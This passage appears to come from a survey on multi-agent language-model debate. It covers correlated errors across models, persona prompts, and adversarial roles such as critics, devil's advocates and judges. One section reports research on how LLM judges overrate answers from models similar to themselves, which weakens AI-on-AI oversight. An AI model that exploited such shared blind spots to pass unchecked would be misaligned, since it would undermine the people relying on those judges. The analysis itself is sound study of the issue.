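Mixed-model teams depend on their models making different mistakes, but models often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the published answers of 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard and 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. For every pair of models, it counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The average was 42 percent on the HuggingFace data and 60 percent on HELM, compared with the 13 and 33 percent expected from random choice. Every HuggingFace pair and 97.5 percent of the HELM pairs agreed more often than random choice would predict.

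Shared ancestry accounts for some of this. In the HuggingFace data, agreement was 6.6 points higher between models from the same company and 7.6 points higher between models with the same base architecture. But two average models with neither in common still agreed about 40 percent of the time. Agreement also rose with accuracy. The HELM regression predicts 60 percent agreement for two average models from different companies, and about 74 percent for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. So the most accurate models, which a designer would most like to combine, also have the most similar errors.

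Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a finer measure. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so their measure, called CAPA, subtracts the agreement one would expect from independent models of the same accuracy:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

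Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models pick the same option, calculated from the probabilities they assign to each option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the same probability for independent models that spread their errors evenly. Two independent models that are each right 70 percent of the time on four-option questions would agree on 0.7² + 0.3²/3, or 52 percent, of the questions. If two real models with the same accuracy agree on 76 percent, CAPA is 0.24/0.48, or 0.5. A CAPA of zero means no more agreement than chance, and one means complete agreement.

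Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five accuracy bands and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. Similarity, measured by CAPA, rose with accuracy, and this trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

Some of the convergence among the best models may be agreement on right answers that a flawed answer key marks wrong. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro and found that even the least similar pair shared wrong answers more often than chance, by almost three standard deviations. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same "wrong" option, but Bradley found that six of those questions had a wrong key or more than one right answer. Such questions are rare in the test,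 but they make up a larger share of a model's recorded errors as it makes fewer real ones.

In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 yes-or-no votes from 28 models on whether a claim had support, a mathematical solution was correct, a program worked, or an answer was true. They modelled each vote as depending on whether a hidden continuous score cleared a threshold, and estimated the correlation between two agents' hidden scores. For repeated samples from one model, the median correlation was 1.00 and the mean 0.84. For open-weight models (those anyone can download) from different families, the mean was about 0.6.

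Mixing families therefore gives a designer more independence than resampling does, though the errors stay far from independent. In Li and Hai's simplest model, where all agents are alike, the error of an unlimited majority is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\rho$ the latent correlation. For agents that are right 80 percent of the time, a value of 0.6 brings the error down from 20 percent to about 14 percent, and no number of further agents brings it lower. The latent correlation can't go straight into the effective-number formula, which needs the correlation between the votes themselves. For these agents that is about 0.37, so even a very large team would count as about 2.7 independent voters.

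Li and Hai's estimates for different-family pairs vary widely around the average. Across the middle 90 percent of them, between 21 and 90 percent of a single agent's error would remain however many agents voted, again for agents at 80 percent. The choice of pair therefore matters a great deal, but a model's family may be a poor guide to it. After allowing for capability and task, Li and Hai found no clear link between belonging to the same family and sharing errors on the items the models should have rejected. Kim and colleagues, who used many more models and a different measure, did find an effect of company and architecture. A designer who wants complementary models would do better to test them on sample questions than to pick different brands.

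Even then, combining the best models may gain little. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges of right and wrong answers, tried all ten possible three-member juries from its five best judges. The best jury scored 89.61 percent, 0.06 points above the best single judge, and a lead that small could easily come from picking the best of ten. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of legal questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best model alone. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

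At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of those questions. This is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that the group "knows" the answer but can't pick it out, because 15 agents guessing at random on four-option questions would include a right answer 98.7 percent of the time. The chance that at least one agent is right is easier to raise in a larger team, so a high figure is weaker evidence that the team knows the answer.

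All these tests offer a fixed set of options, and every model may choose the same wrong one. Agents' mistakes can differ more when they write their own answers, but the research covered here largely hasn't measured how much they do.

### Similar models as judges of one another

Similarity among models also weakens the claim that a group can recognise the right answer, because a model is unlikely to catch another's mistake if it makes the same one.

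Kim and colleagues show the simplest case of this by using one model's answers as the key for marking the others. The judging model gives credit for a wrong answer whenever it made the same mistake. It therefore overrates most weaker models, especially those from the same company. It underrates stronger models because it marks them down wherever they are right and it is wrong.

Goel and colleagues gave 39 models 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions without the answer options, then asked nine judges, which had no answer key, whether each free-text reply was correct. They measured similarity separately, on the multiple-choice version of the same questions. Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of that correlation comes from accuracy, since strong judges resemble strong models, but after controlling for accuracy the correlations still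 ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though Qwen2.5-7B had scored lower on the multiple-choice version, with 41 percent against 51 percent.

An outside judge is therefore not enough if it makes the same mistakes as the debaters. These findings are correlations across models, and Goel and colleagues note that proving causation would require making a model less similar without making it less capable. The findings also concern scores for whole sets of answers. A judge choosing between two arguments in a debate has more information, but it still has the same blind spots.

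### The argument from human groups

Proposals for diverse agents often draw on research about people. The best-known claim comes from Hong and Page (2004), who argue in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* that a team drawn at random from a varied pool of capable problem solvers beats a team of the best individuals, because the best individuals in a large pool resemble one another.

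Their main evidence is a simulation. The problem is a ring of 2,000 points with random heights, where higher points are better solutions. A problem solver is a short list of step lengths, such as (3, 7, 12). From point 112, it checks point 115 and moves there if that is higher. It then checks seven steps ahead of its current position, then twelve, and repeats the cycle until no step leads higher. Team members take turns, each starting where the last one got stuck. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) reran a version with nine-member teams on 1,000 random rings in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*. Teams of randomly chosen solvers reached an average height of 94.82, compared with 92.53 for teams of the best individual solvers, and did better in 97.6 percent of the runs.

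Hong and Page added a theorem, which the mathematician Abigail Thompson attacks as nearly empty in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). The theorem assumes that no solver always succeeds alone, that wherever one solver gets stuck another can improve, and that extra copies of a solver add nothing. Thompson illustrates the proof with a die that picks among six solvers. If the die is thrown fifty times, the resulting team almost certainly includes all six, who together always find the best solution. If it is thrown 10,000 times and the best fifty picks are kept, the team is fifty copies of the single best solver, who sometimes fails. The varied team wins, but only because the assumptions guarantee it. Thompson objects that applying the theorem to hiring would require many identical copies of people.

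Thompson also reran the simulation and got the same result, but credited it to randomness because teams chosen to be as diverse as possible did worse than the typical random team. The replies to her are more convincing on this point. She used Hong and Page's own measure of diversity, which compares two lists place by place, so (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) count as completely different although they contain the same steps. Grim and colleagues instead built teams that covered as many different step lengths as possible, and these teams clearly beat random ones. Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, also defends diversity as the explanation. Kuehn, in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, rejects most of Thompson's criticisms as wrong or irrelevant but values her discussion of randomisation. Grim and colleagues accept that the theorem needed an extra condition about ties, which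 is easy to add. This repairs the proof but doesn't make the theorem's assumptions any more realistic for people.

The more serious limit is that the result depends on the kind of problem. On a completely random ring, the solver that does best on one problem has no advantage on the next, so the "best" team consists of lucky solvers. Grim and colleagues made neighbouring heights more alike, which lets skill carry over from one ring to another. Beyond a modest degree of smoothness, the best individuals won by a small margin. A larger pool of possible step lengths shifted the result back towards the random teams. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, a replication of Hong and Page's models, concludes that they can't reliably show whether or when diversity beats ability. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reviews research finding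 that diversity tends to matter more when people estimate a quantity, and ability when they solve hard technical or mathematical problems. Debating models are usually tested on the second kind of task.

Smaldino, Moser and colleagues (2023), in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, compared several families of models and proposed that many ways of improving a group work by delaying convergence, which keeps different candidate solutions in play for longer. Varied starting beliefs, varied search methods, sparse communication, intermittent contact and reluctance to copy others all have this effect. The diversity has to be transient because a group that never converges has no solution to use. Groups take longer to reach a solution this way, and Smaldino and colleagues expect little benefit on problems simple enough to solve by trial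 and error.

### Which conditions do language-model agents meet?

Some of the artificial assumptions suit software better than people. Thompson observed that algorithms, unlike people, can duplicate each other exactly, and Li and Hai found a near-perfect correlation for repeated samples, which comes close to Hong and Page's assumption that a copy adds nothing. That assumption doesn't always hold, since votes among copies of one model beat a single answer in *Debate or Vote*. Agents in a debate also normally share a goal and pass on what they have found, as Smaldino and colleagues' models require.

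However, a language model's skill carries over from one question to the next. A model that is strong on this year's algebra problems will usually be strong on next year's. The smooth rings, where ability tends to matter more than diversity, are therefore a closer comparison than the random ones.

The largest gap between the human models and debate is in whether agents can recognize a better solution. Hankins, Muldoon and Schaefer (2023), in *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?*, list agreement on how good a solution is among the main and most restrictive assumptions of the Hong–Page model. A solver on the ring can see the height of any point it reaches, so it never trades a better solution for a worse one. A debating agent sees only an answer and an argument, and Hao and colleagues found that it sometimes gives up a right answer for a wrong one that its peers prefer.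 One good discovery is enough in the human models because everyone who sees it adopts it, but in a debate it can still be outvoted.

Running proposed code against reliable tests is much closer to the ring, because the results show every agent which solutions work. But the same tests can also identify working solutions among independent attempts, without any discussion.

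## Giving each agent a different persona

The easiest way to make copies of one model differ is to add a few sentences to each agent's prompt that give it a different persona. The model, the question and the voting rule stay the same.

Motger and colleagues find three kinds of material in these descriptions. A background covers who the agent is and what it knows, such as an occupation, a specialty or a nationality. A personality covers how it argues, for instance whether it is stubborn or willing to be persuaded. A stance is a position to defend, as with the "angel" and "devil" debaters in some designs, who differ more in the side they are assigned than in what they know. Thinking styles fall somewhere between background and personality. Some designers take them from Six Thinking Hats, a scheme for human meetings that separates six modes of thought, and assign different modes to different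 agents.

### Two prompts for the coat question

Here are two invented personas for the question about the 200-euro coat whose price rises by 20 percent and then falls by 20 percent.

> You are an accountant with twenty years of experience in retail. Answer as an accountant would.

> You distrust shortcuts with percentages. For every percentage in the question, write down the amount it applies to before you calculate.

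The accountant prompt gives the model an identity but doesn't specify how to act on it. It may make the agent more careful, or it may only lead the agent to mention margins and stock. The other prompt assigns no identity but directly addresses the likely mistake. An agent that follows it has to write that the cut applies to 240 euros, which makes it hard to then claim that the two changes cancel.

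But if the second prompt works, the designer could give it to all three agents. The group would then do better because every member had improved, and differences among them would play no part. An experiment that credits varied personas with a gain should therefore also test a team in which every agent has the best single persona. To write a prompt like the second one, the designer also has to suspect where the trap lies, which is often the hard part of an unfamiliar question.

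### Where personas come from, and how common they are

Many designers write a fixed panel of personas by hand. One system in the survey casts its debaters as historical philosophers, and another gives four agents complementary programming specialties. This approach gives designers full control, but they have to guess which perspectives will matter.

Other systems have a model read the question and propose suitable participants. ChoiceMates, which helps people choose products, creates three to six agents for each query. This makes the panel fit the question better, but the model that picks the participants has the same blind spots as the model that plays them.

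A program can also draw new personas from a large pool for each question. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, built their pool by combining values of 26 attributes, including age, country, political ideology and hobbies. They sampled 2,000 combinations and discarded 856 as incomplete or inconsistent, leaving 1,144 personas.

Motger and colleagues counted how often debate designs use each practice. Their percentages are out of 151 designs from 141 papers, because some papers test more than one design. Their searches ended in July 2025.

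| What the survey counted | Share of designs |
|---|---|
| At least two agents have different personas | 53.6% |
| All agents share one persona | 44.4% |
| No persona beyond the task prompt | 53.6% |
| Personas written by hand | 28.5% |
| Personas generated automatically | 17.9% |

The figure 53.6 percent appears twice, in the first two rows for designs whose agents have different personas and in the last three for designs that specify no persona. Only 70 designs, or 46.4 percent, specify personas, yet 81 count as having different ones. At least eleven designs must therefore differ in something that counts as a persona in one tally but not the other, perhaps the agents' functional roles. At most about 46 percent of designs deliberately write different personas. According to the survey, few of them test the personas as a separate variable, so their popularity is weak evidence of whether they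 work.

### Why a persona might help

A persona changes the text the model continues, so it can shift an agent's starting probabilities over what Estornell and Liu call concepts. Two agents with different personas may then give different first answers, and each may notice a flaw in the other's reply that an agent with the same persona would have missed.

Personas change a model's behaviour more than rewording the prompt does. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, gave 162 personas to seven models and tested them on five datasets, some with factual questions and some about beliefs and values. Because models also react to trivial changes of wording, the study used 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" as a control. Answers varied more across the personas than across the paraphrases for every model and dataset, though more varied answers are not necessarily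 better.

The best-known evidence that varied personas improve a debate comes from *ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Two GPT-3.5 agents judged which of two chatbots had better answered an open-ended question, speaking in turn, twice each. Their verdicts were compared with the majority verdict of three people. Agents with different personas matched the human verdict 60.0 percent of the time. When both agents had the same description, which identified them only as annotators, they matched it 53.8 percent of the time, the same as a single agent. Chan and colleagues concluded that varied role prompts were essential.

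The test had 80 questions, so the difference between 60.0 and 53.8 percent is 48 correct verdicts against 43. With GPT-4, the debate beat a single agent by two verdicts, 51 to 49. Chan and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose the most likely continuation almost every time. Two agents with the same prompt then have very little to make them differ, except that one speaks after the other. A stricter control would have sampled four judgements from one prompt at a normal temperature and taken a vote. Without it, we can't tell whether the personas helped more than ordinary random variation would have.

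Still, judging texts is a task where a persona could plausibly matter. The three human annotators agreed with the final human verdict only 69 to 76 percent of the time, because a reply can be better in one respect and worse in another. In a debate that Chan and colleagues print, one agent prefers the more detailed of two replies about coping with stress, and another points out that the other reply is more concise. Both are right, so the verdict depends on how they weigh detail against concision.

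### One model playing every part

Wang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models*, tried a method that needs less computation, called Solo Performance Prompting, in which a single model writes the whole discussion as one text. The model lists the participants the task seems to need, has each contribute what they know, drafts a solution as an "AI Assistant", and then revises it using the participants' criticism. For a story that had to mention the last song on the singer Jay Chou's second album, GPT-4 included a Jay Chou fan, who supplied the title before the writing began.

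They compared this with a plain prompt and with a prompt that asked for a plan or a series of steps first. The scores below are percentages for GPT-4.

| Task | Plain prompt | Step by step | Personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story containing the answers to 5 trivia questions | 74.6 | 67.1 | 79.9 |
| Story containing the answers to 10 trivia questions | 77.0 | 68.5 | 84.7 |
| Word-guessing game for two players | 75.4 | 72.7 | 79.0 |
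| Logic puzzles | 57.7 | 65.8 | 68.3 |

The personas' largest gain over the plain prompt is 10.6 points, on the logic puzzles, but step-by-step reasoning without personas already brings 8.1 of those points. Their largest gain over the better of the two other prompts is 7.7 points, on the story with ten trivia questions, which needs facts from many fields. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 gained nothing from the method, and Llama 2 often listed the participants and then stopped.

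GPT-4's improvement may have come from the personas or from recalling facts before writing. Wang and colleagues came closest to separating the two with a variant that kept the procedure but fixed the participants as an "AI Assistant" and an "Expert". This variant did worse on every task, which suggests that specific personas help. But it also sometimes stopped before giving an answer, so part of the gap may be due to a formatting failure. Adding a detailed profile to each persona brought no improvement over a bare title such as "Film Expert".

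Solo Performance Prompting differs from the usual multi-agent debate because one model writes every contribution with all the earlier ones in its context, so there are no independent first answers to pool. Wang and colleagues didn't compare the method with a vote, and they wrote that it was unclear how much a persona improves a model's knowledge of a field. Later designers kept the idea of choosing participants to suit the question, but most gave each participant its own agent.

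### Does an expert persona make a model more expert?

The main argument against personas is that a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that hold what the model has learned. An agent told that it is a lawyer has no more legal knowledge than the other agents running on the same model, and every persona keeps that model's misconceptions.

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested how personas affect factual accuracy without any debate. They gave open models from four families 2,410 multiple-choice questions from 26 subjects, each under 162 personas. Of these, 112 were occupations and most of the rest were relationships such as mother or friend. No persona did significantly better than using none, most had no detectable effect, and some lowered accuracy. None of the 162 had a detectable effect on two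 Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 72 billion parameters.

Matching the persona to the subject helped by only about 0.4 percentage points. Telling the model it was talking to a given person worked slightly better than telling the model it was that person. If personas worked by bringing out the model's expertise, one would expect the opposite.

Zheng and colleagues also used the answer key to pick the best persona for each question, which raised accuracy significantly. This gain is little evidence that the personas helped, because 162 random guesses at a four-option question would almost always include the right answer. Automatic methods of choosing the persona in advance did little better than choosing at random, and on Qwen they did worse. So far, there is no sign that the right persona brings out a hidden skill.

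For debate, it matters more whether different personas fail on different questions. An appendix to the same paper gives some evidence. Zheng and colleagues recorded each persona's accuracy on each of the 2,410 questions, then compared the personas using cosine similarity. For Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5, the similarities cluster near the maximum of 1, while the personas of the older FLAN-T5 model differ more. But cosine similarity tends to be high anyway. Two agents that are each right 70 percent of the time would score 0.7 even if their errors were unrelated, and more if their accuracy is an average over several wordings of the prompt. The clustering therefore suggests that the personas share errors, but it isn't a proper measure of this.

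*Principled Personas* (2025) proposes that relevant expertise in a persona should help and that irrelevant details should make no difference. In its tests, expert personas often helped or left performance unchanged, but they sometimes lowered it. Irrelevant attributes such as a name or a colour frequently lowered performance, even in the largest models, which gives designers a reason to leave out invented biographies. These results are compatible with those of Zheng and colleagues, who averaged over many personas unrelated to the question and also found a small benefit when the persona matched it. Ferreira and colleagues found that personas also lowered accuracy in debate.

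A small loss of accuracy matters more than it might seem. Suppose three copies are each right 70 percent of the time. On 80 percent of questions they are all right or all wrong together, and on the rest their answers are independent. Their vote is right 71.7 percent of the time:

$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.784 = 0.717.$$

Now suppose personas lower each agent's accuracy by two points, to 68 percent. To keep the vote as accurate as before, they would also have to reduce the share of questions on which the agents succeed or fail together from 80 to about 53 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much less alike the agents' errors must become to offset a small loss of accuracy.

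### Many personas, few behaviours

Xiao and colleagues studied how much variety 1,144 personas produce. Eight models, including some trained specially for role-play, answered a 44-item personality questionnaire and judged 131 moral scenarios under each persona. The models also wrote short introductions of themselves. Every agent worked alone, so any similarity between agents could not have come from debate.

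Xiao and colleagues compared the personas' answers to the personality questionnaire with those of 2,058 people in the United States. They drew a neighbourhood around each person's set of answers and counted how many neighbourhoods contained at least one persona. Coverage ranged from 6 to 80 percent. They also estimated the number of independent directions in which answers varied locally. This was 14.4 for the people and between 4.6 and 7.3 for all but one of the models. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 hardly helped.

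The moral scenarios are closer to what debating agents do, because there the agent has to reach a judgement. For each scenario, Xiao and colleagues computed the effective number of options that the personas used,

$$E = \frac{1}{\sum_c p_c^2},$$

where $p_c$ is the share of personas that chose option $c$. With five options, $E$ is 5 if the personas spread evenly and 1 if they all agree. Qwen3-4B averaged 1.20, which is about what one gets when 91 percent of the personas choose one option and the rest choose another. On 17 of the 131 scenarios, all 1,144 personas gave the same answer. Political ideology explained at most half a percent of the variation in any model's moral judgements, although the prompt stated it.

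Similar answers from different personas on one task don't predict similar answers on another. CoSER-Llama-8B, a role-play model, gave the middle answer to 84 percent of the personality items but used the widest range of options on the moral scenarios ($E = 4.27$). Designers therefore need to test a set of personas on each task they plan to use it for.

Varied answers also don't always show that personas are working. MiniMax-M2-Her produced some of the most varied answers, but it followed its persona instructions poorly, and three introductions written for the same persona differed almost as much as introductions written for different ones. Most of that variety came from random sampling, so the designer could have had it without personas. The models that followed their assigned traits most faithfully exaggerated them far beyond the differences found among people.

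The results undermine the assumption that a long, detailed description gives an agent correspondingly distinct judgement. They don't measure correlated errors, because personality questionnaires and moral scenarios have no answer key. Most of the eight models were also fairly small, and none was a leading proprietary system.

### Do agents keep their personas during a debate?

A persona that changes an agent's first answer can still lose its effect once the agent reads what the others have written. By the second round, the persona is one paragraph of instructions in a prompt that also contains several pages of debate.

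Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, gave GPT-3.5 agents national identities and put them in groups of five to discuss survey questions about international relations. Each agent first answered in private. The experimenters dropped agents whose answers didn't fit the survey results for their country, so the debates started with agents that answered in line with their personas. After the discussion, each agent answered the same question in private again.

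| Opinions before the debate | The agent's position | Gave a different private answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All five agree | With everyone | 29.0% |
| Four against one | One of the four | 46.4% |
| Four against one | Alone | 53.5% |
| Three, one and one | One of the three | 53.9% |
| Three, one and one | Alone | 75.8% |
| All five differ | Alone | 81.2% |

Agents in a minority changed their opinions more often, as one would expect from conformity. But the lone dissenter in a four-to-one group was only seven percentage points more likely to change than the agents in the majority, and more than a quarter of agents changed even when everybody had started with the same opinion. Much of this change looks like instability. Unlike Hao and colleagues, the experiment did not include a control in which agents answered again without a discussion, so it can't show how much of the change came from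 conformity and how much from instability.

In 15.6 percent of cases, an agent ended the debate with an opinion that neither it nor any other agent had expressed. The share was 8.9 percent when the instructions asked for collaboration instead of debate. Some agents also took on another identity. Baltaji and colleagues found that agents introduced themselves with the wrong nationality in 3.12 percent of debate messages and 0.26 percent of collaboration messages. They searched for phrases in which agents stated a nationality, so they would have missed an agent that argued from another country's position without saying so. Most of these slips came right after another message had mentioned a nationality from outside the group. Telling agents to stand firm in their beliefs did not prevent the slips.

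Each persona also influenced the other agents. The agent that opened a discussion sometimes abandoned its private opinion as soon as it learned which nationalities were taking part, before anyone else had spoken. This happened more in groups with more varied opinions. Baltaji and colleagues suggest that the model treats the other identities as more text in the prompt, and that each identity brings up the opinions associated with it. If so, an agent that sees everyone's personas can guess their answers, and hiding the personas might preserve some variety. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer ones may hold a role better, but this would need testing.

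In *The Social Laboratory*, Reza (2025) examined whether contrasting personas stop debaters from converging. An "evidence-driven analyst" and a "values-focused ethicist", both running on the small model Llama-3.2-3B, debated 362 contentious topics from an online forum under a neutral moderator. Nobody told them to agree. Reza measured how similar their final positions were in meaning by converting each position into a list of numbers and comparing the lists, with a score of 1 for identical. The average similarity was 0.880 after three rounds and 0.892 after seven.

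Similarity scores are high partly because the debaters share a topic. Even in a debate that Reza presents as a case of growing polarisation, the score ended at 0.770. Reza also didn't test a pair of debaters without personas, so the analyst and the ethicist may have converged more slowly than two plain copies would have. The scores show that these personas didn't keep the debaters far apart, but not whether the personas delayed agreement.

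In a second experiment, both debaters were "contrarians" who ran on a larger model, gpt-oss-20B, and debated 100 topics for five rounds. With a neutral moderator, their final similarity scores varied widely, and many debates ended between 0.3 and 0.7. When the moderator had a consensus-builder persona, the scores shifted towards high agreement. The contrarians' reports of their own confidence and effort stayed nearly the same, though such self-reports are weak evidence. Telling debaters to disagree can therefore keep their positions apart for a while, but a single agent told to build consensus can undo much of that effect. Because the two experiments used different models, the whole difference between their results can't be attributed to the contrarian personas.

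### A different consideration or only a different voice

A persona supplies a different consideration when it changes what the agent examines or how it works through the question. PhishDebate, a system in the survey that looks for fraudulent websites, has one agent inspect the web address, another the page's code, another the text and another the use of a brand. These agents can disagree for good reasons because each examines different evidence. In text evaluation, where the verdict depends on several criteria, a persona can focus an agent on one of them, such as accuracy or brevity. On the coat question, the prompt about writing down amounts adds a calculation step that the agent might otherwise skip.

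A persona that specifies only an occupation is more likely to change only how the agent sounds, as with the accountant and the shopkeeper who both arrive at 200 euros. This risk is greatest when the question has one right answer that the model either can or can't work out.

A designer can test whether personas help before running any debate. The agents answer a few hundred sample questions independently, once with the personas and once as plain copies at the same temperature. If the personas help, the agents should miss the same questions less often, without losing so much accuracy that their vote gets worse. The designer can then repeat the test with the identities removed and only the concrete instructions kept. If the results stay the same, the identities were unnecessary.

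## Separating roles: opponents, critics and judges

Unlike a persona, which gives an agent an identity, a role gives it a job. An agent prompted as an accountant gets the same question as the others and writes the same kind of reply. An opponent gets another agent's answer and has to argue against it. A judge reads the other agents' answers and chooses between them, and may never work out its own. Roles can therefore change what an agent reads, when it writes and whether its answer counts. The labels overlap in practice. For example, "angel" and "devil" sound like personas, but a devil that must reject whatever the angel proposes has a role.

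Appointing an opponent is a more direct way to stop agents agreeing too early than giving them personas. It makes disagreement part of the procedure, whereas agents with different personas may still agree.

### Three ways to divide the work

In a debate between opposing sides, a judge decides the outcome. A debate about the 200-euro coat whose price rises and then falls by 20 percent could run like this.

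1. The affirmative side answers first. It gives 200 euros, because the two changes cancel out.
2. The negative side reads that answer. Its instructions are to disagree, so it looks for another answer and gives 192, with the calculation.
3. The judge reads both. If one answer convinces it, the debate ends. If not, each side replies again.
4. When the rounds run out, the judge has to settle on an answer from what it has read.

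A proposer with a critic is a simpler arrangement. The proposer answers 200 and gives its reasoning. The critic checks the steps and points out that the second 20 percent applies to 240, but it doesn't have to offer a price of its own. The proposer then revises or defends its answer, and the critic checks it again. If the critic comments only once, the exchange is one-way feedback, which Motger and colleagues don't count as debate.

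A standing dissenter joins an ordinary debate and argues against whatever most of the others currently believe. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) contains a similar prompt for a model that helps human groups choose between applicants. The prompt tells the model to state the current consensus, pick a candidate who could rival it and give strong reasons for that candidate in at most 75 words, without inventing facts about anyone. In a group of language-model agents, the dissenter's vote shouldn't count, because it goes against the majority even when the majority is right.

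A critic is free to approve an answer, so the fact that it objects can be evidence that the answer is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that a critic objects to 80 percent of wrong answers and 20 percent of right ones. An objection then multiplies the odds that the answer is wrong by four, before anyone has read the argument. An opponent told to disagree objects to every answer, so its objection is not evidence until someone reads the argument and works out whether it is sound.

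### Degeneration of thought

The best-known design with opposing sides comes from Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*. They wanted to fix what they called "degeneration of thought" in self-reflection, where a single agent criticises and revises its own answer. Once the agent was confident, it produced no new ideas, even if its answer was wrong. To measure this, they ran five rounds of self-reflection and five of debate, and marked by hand whether each reply contradicted the one before. Self-reflecting agents seldom contradicted their previous reply.

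The problem may be narrower than its name suggests. Hao and colleagues found that GPT-4o often changed its answer when it reconsidered alone, at least on questions where its copies disagreed. An agent is more likely to keep a wrong answer when every copy tends to give the same one, and Liang and colleagues chose two tasks with many such questions.

One task was to translate ambiguous Chinese sentences into English, including one that literally says an army "eats up" an enemy division. GPT-3.5 translated it word for word both before and after self-reflection. In the debate, the negative side objected that the verb means "eliminate" in a military context, and the judge agreed. Professional translators rated the translations from 1 to 5.

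| Method | Ambiguous words | Ambiguous grammar, no context | Ambiguous grammar, with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 3.14 | 3.43 | 3.57 |
| Best of four translations, chosen by a scoring program | 3.16 | 3.46 | 3.58 |
| Self-reflection | 3.43 | 3.46 | 3.63 |
| Debate | 3.78 | 3.67 | 3.67 |
| GPT-4 alone | 3.41 | 3.63 | 3.65 |

Debate helped most with ambiguous words, where GPT-3.5 with it scored higher than GPT-4. With grammar that context could resolve, debate added only a tenth of a point to the plain model's score. The best-of-four method, the closest here to a vote, brought almost no improvement, as one would expect if all four translations contain the same literal reading.

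The other task was 200 arithmetic questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. GPT-3.5 got 26.0 percent right by itself, 28.0 percent with step-by-step reasoning, 27.5 percent with self-reflection, 29.5 percent with a majority vote and 37.0 percent with debate. GPT-4 alone got 51.0 percent. Debate beat the vote by 15 questions, but the vote may have been a weak baseline. Liang and colleagues don't say how many answers it included, and they report setting the temperature to zero, where repeated answers hardly vary. Debate generated 2.46 times as many tokens as a single step-by-step answer, so a vote using about as many tokens as debate would have needed only two or three answers, as long as they could differ.

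In one of these questions, Alice walks up a hill at 1 metre per second and down at 3, and the agents must find her average speed. The affirmative side averaged the two numbers and answered 2. The negative side first objected, wrongly, that nobody could answer without knowing the distance. But this objection moved the discussion from averaging speeds to dividing distance by time, and the judge eventually chose the right answer, 1.5. This suggests that a mistaken objection can help if it makes the agents look at the problem again.

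Debate also beat step-by-step reasoning by 1.6 to 8.8 points on five more ordinary tests of mathematics and logic, but those comparisons don't include a vote.

### How much opposition to ask for

Liang and colleagues tried four wordings of the general instruction to both debaters. The mildest required full agreement on every point, and the harshest forbade any agreement. The default instruction was only that the debaters needn't fully agree, since the aim was to find the correct answer. The debaters needed some permission to disagree to produce good translations. With the harshest wording, they disagreed 98.8 percent of the time but didn't produce the best results, perhaps because they then argued to win.

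The judge ended most debates after one round, and when Liang and colleagues forced the debates to continue, the translations got worse. Increasing the number of debaters from two to four also lowered the human rating from 3.69 to 3.49, and in some transcripts the agents seemed to be losing track of what the others had written.

In *Should we be going MAD?*, Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023) found that the same design did badly on other questions. They used GPT-3.5 to compare several debate designs with methods that involve no debate. On MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam, the best version of Liang's design scored 58 percent. Among the methods without debate, a single agent and a majority vote each scored 60 percent, and Medprompt, which pools answers to reshuffled versions of a question, scored 65 percent. Across all their datasets, the design's final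 answers were on average less accurate than the first agent's opening answers. Smit and colleagues attributed this to the devil agent, which had to contradict the first agent even when that agent was right.

Smit and colleagues then added "you should agree with the other agents X% of the time" to the prompt. An agent that sees one question at a time can't keep to a quota, so X can only serve as a rough guide to how readily it should object. Even so, on 376 medical questions, adjusting X improved the accuracy of Liang's design by about 15 percent and that of Du and colleagues' design by about 5 percent, while ChatEval's hardly changed. With X set to 90, Liang's design went from worst to best on the full MedQA set, ahead of Medprompt and the vote. The 376 questions came from that set, so they tuned X partly on the questions they used to test it. The same setting also worked for GPT-4, but not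 for Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mistral.

On Liang's counter-intuitive arithmetic, the pattern reversed, and strong disagreement gave better results. A little algebra shows why the best amount of opposition should depend on the questions. Let $p$ be the share of opening answers that are right. Suppose the debate corrects a share $r$ of the wrong ones and spoils a share $s$ of the right ones. Accuracy afterwards is

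$$p(1-s) + (1-p)r,$$

which is higher than $p$ only if

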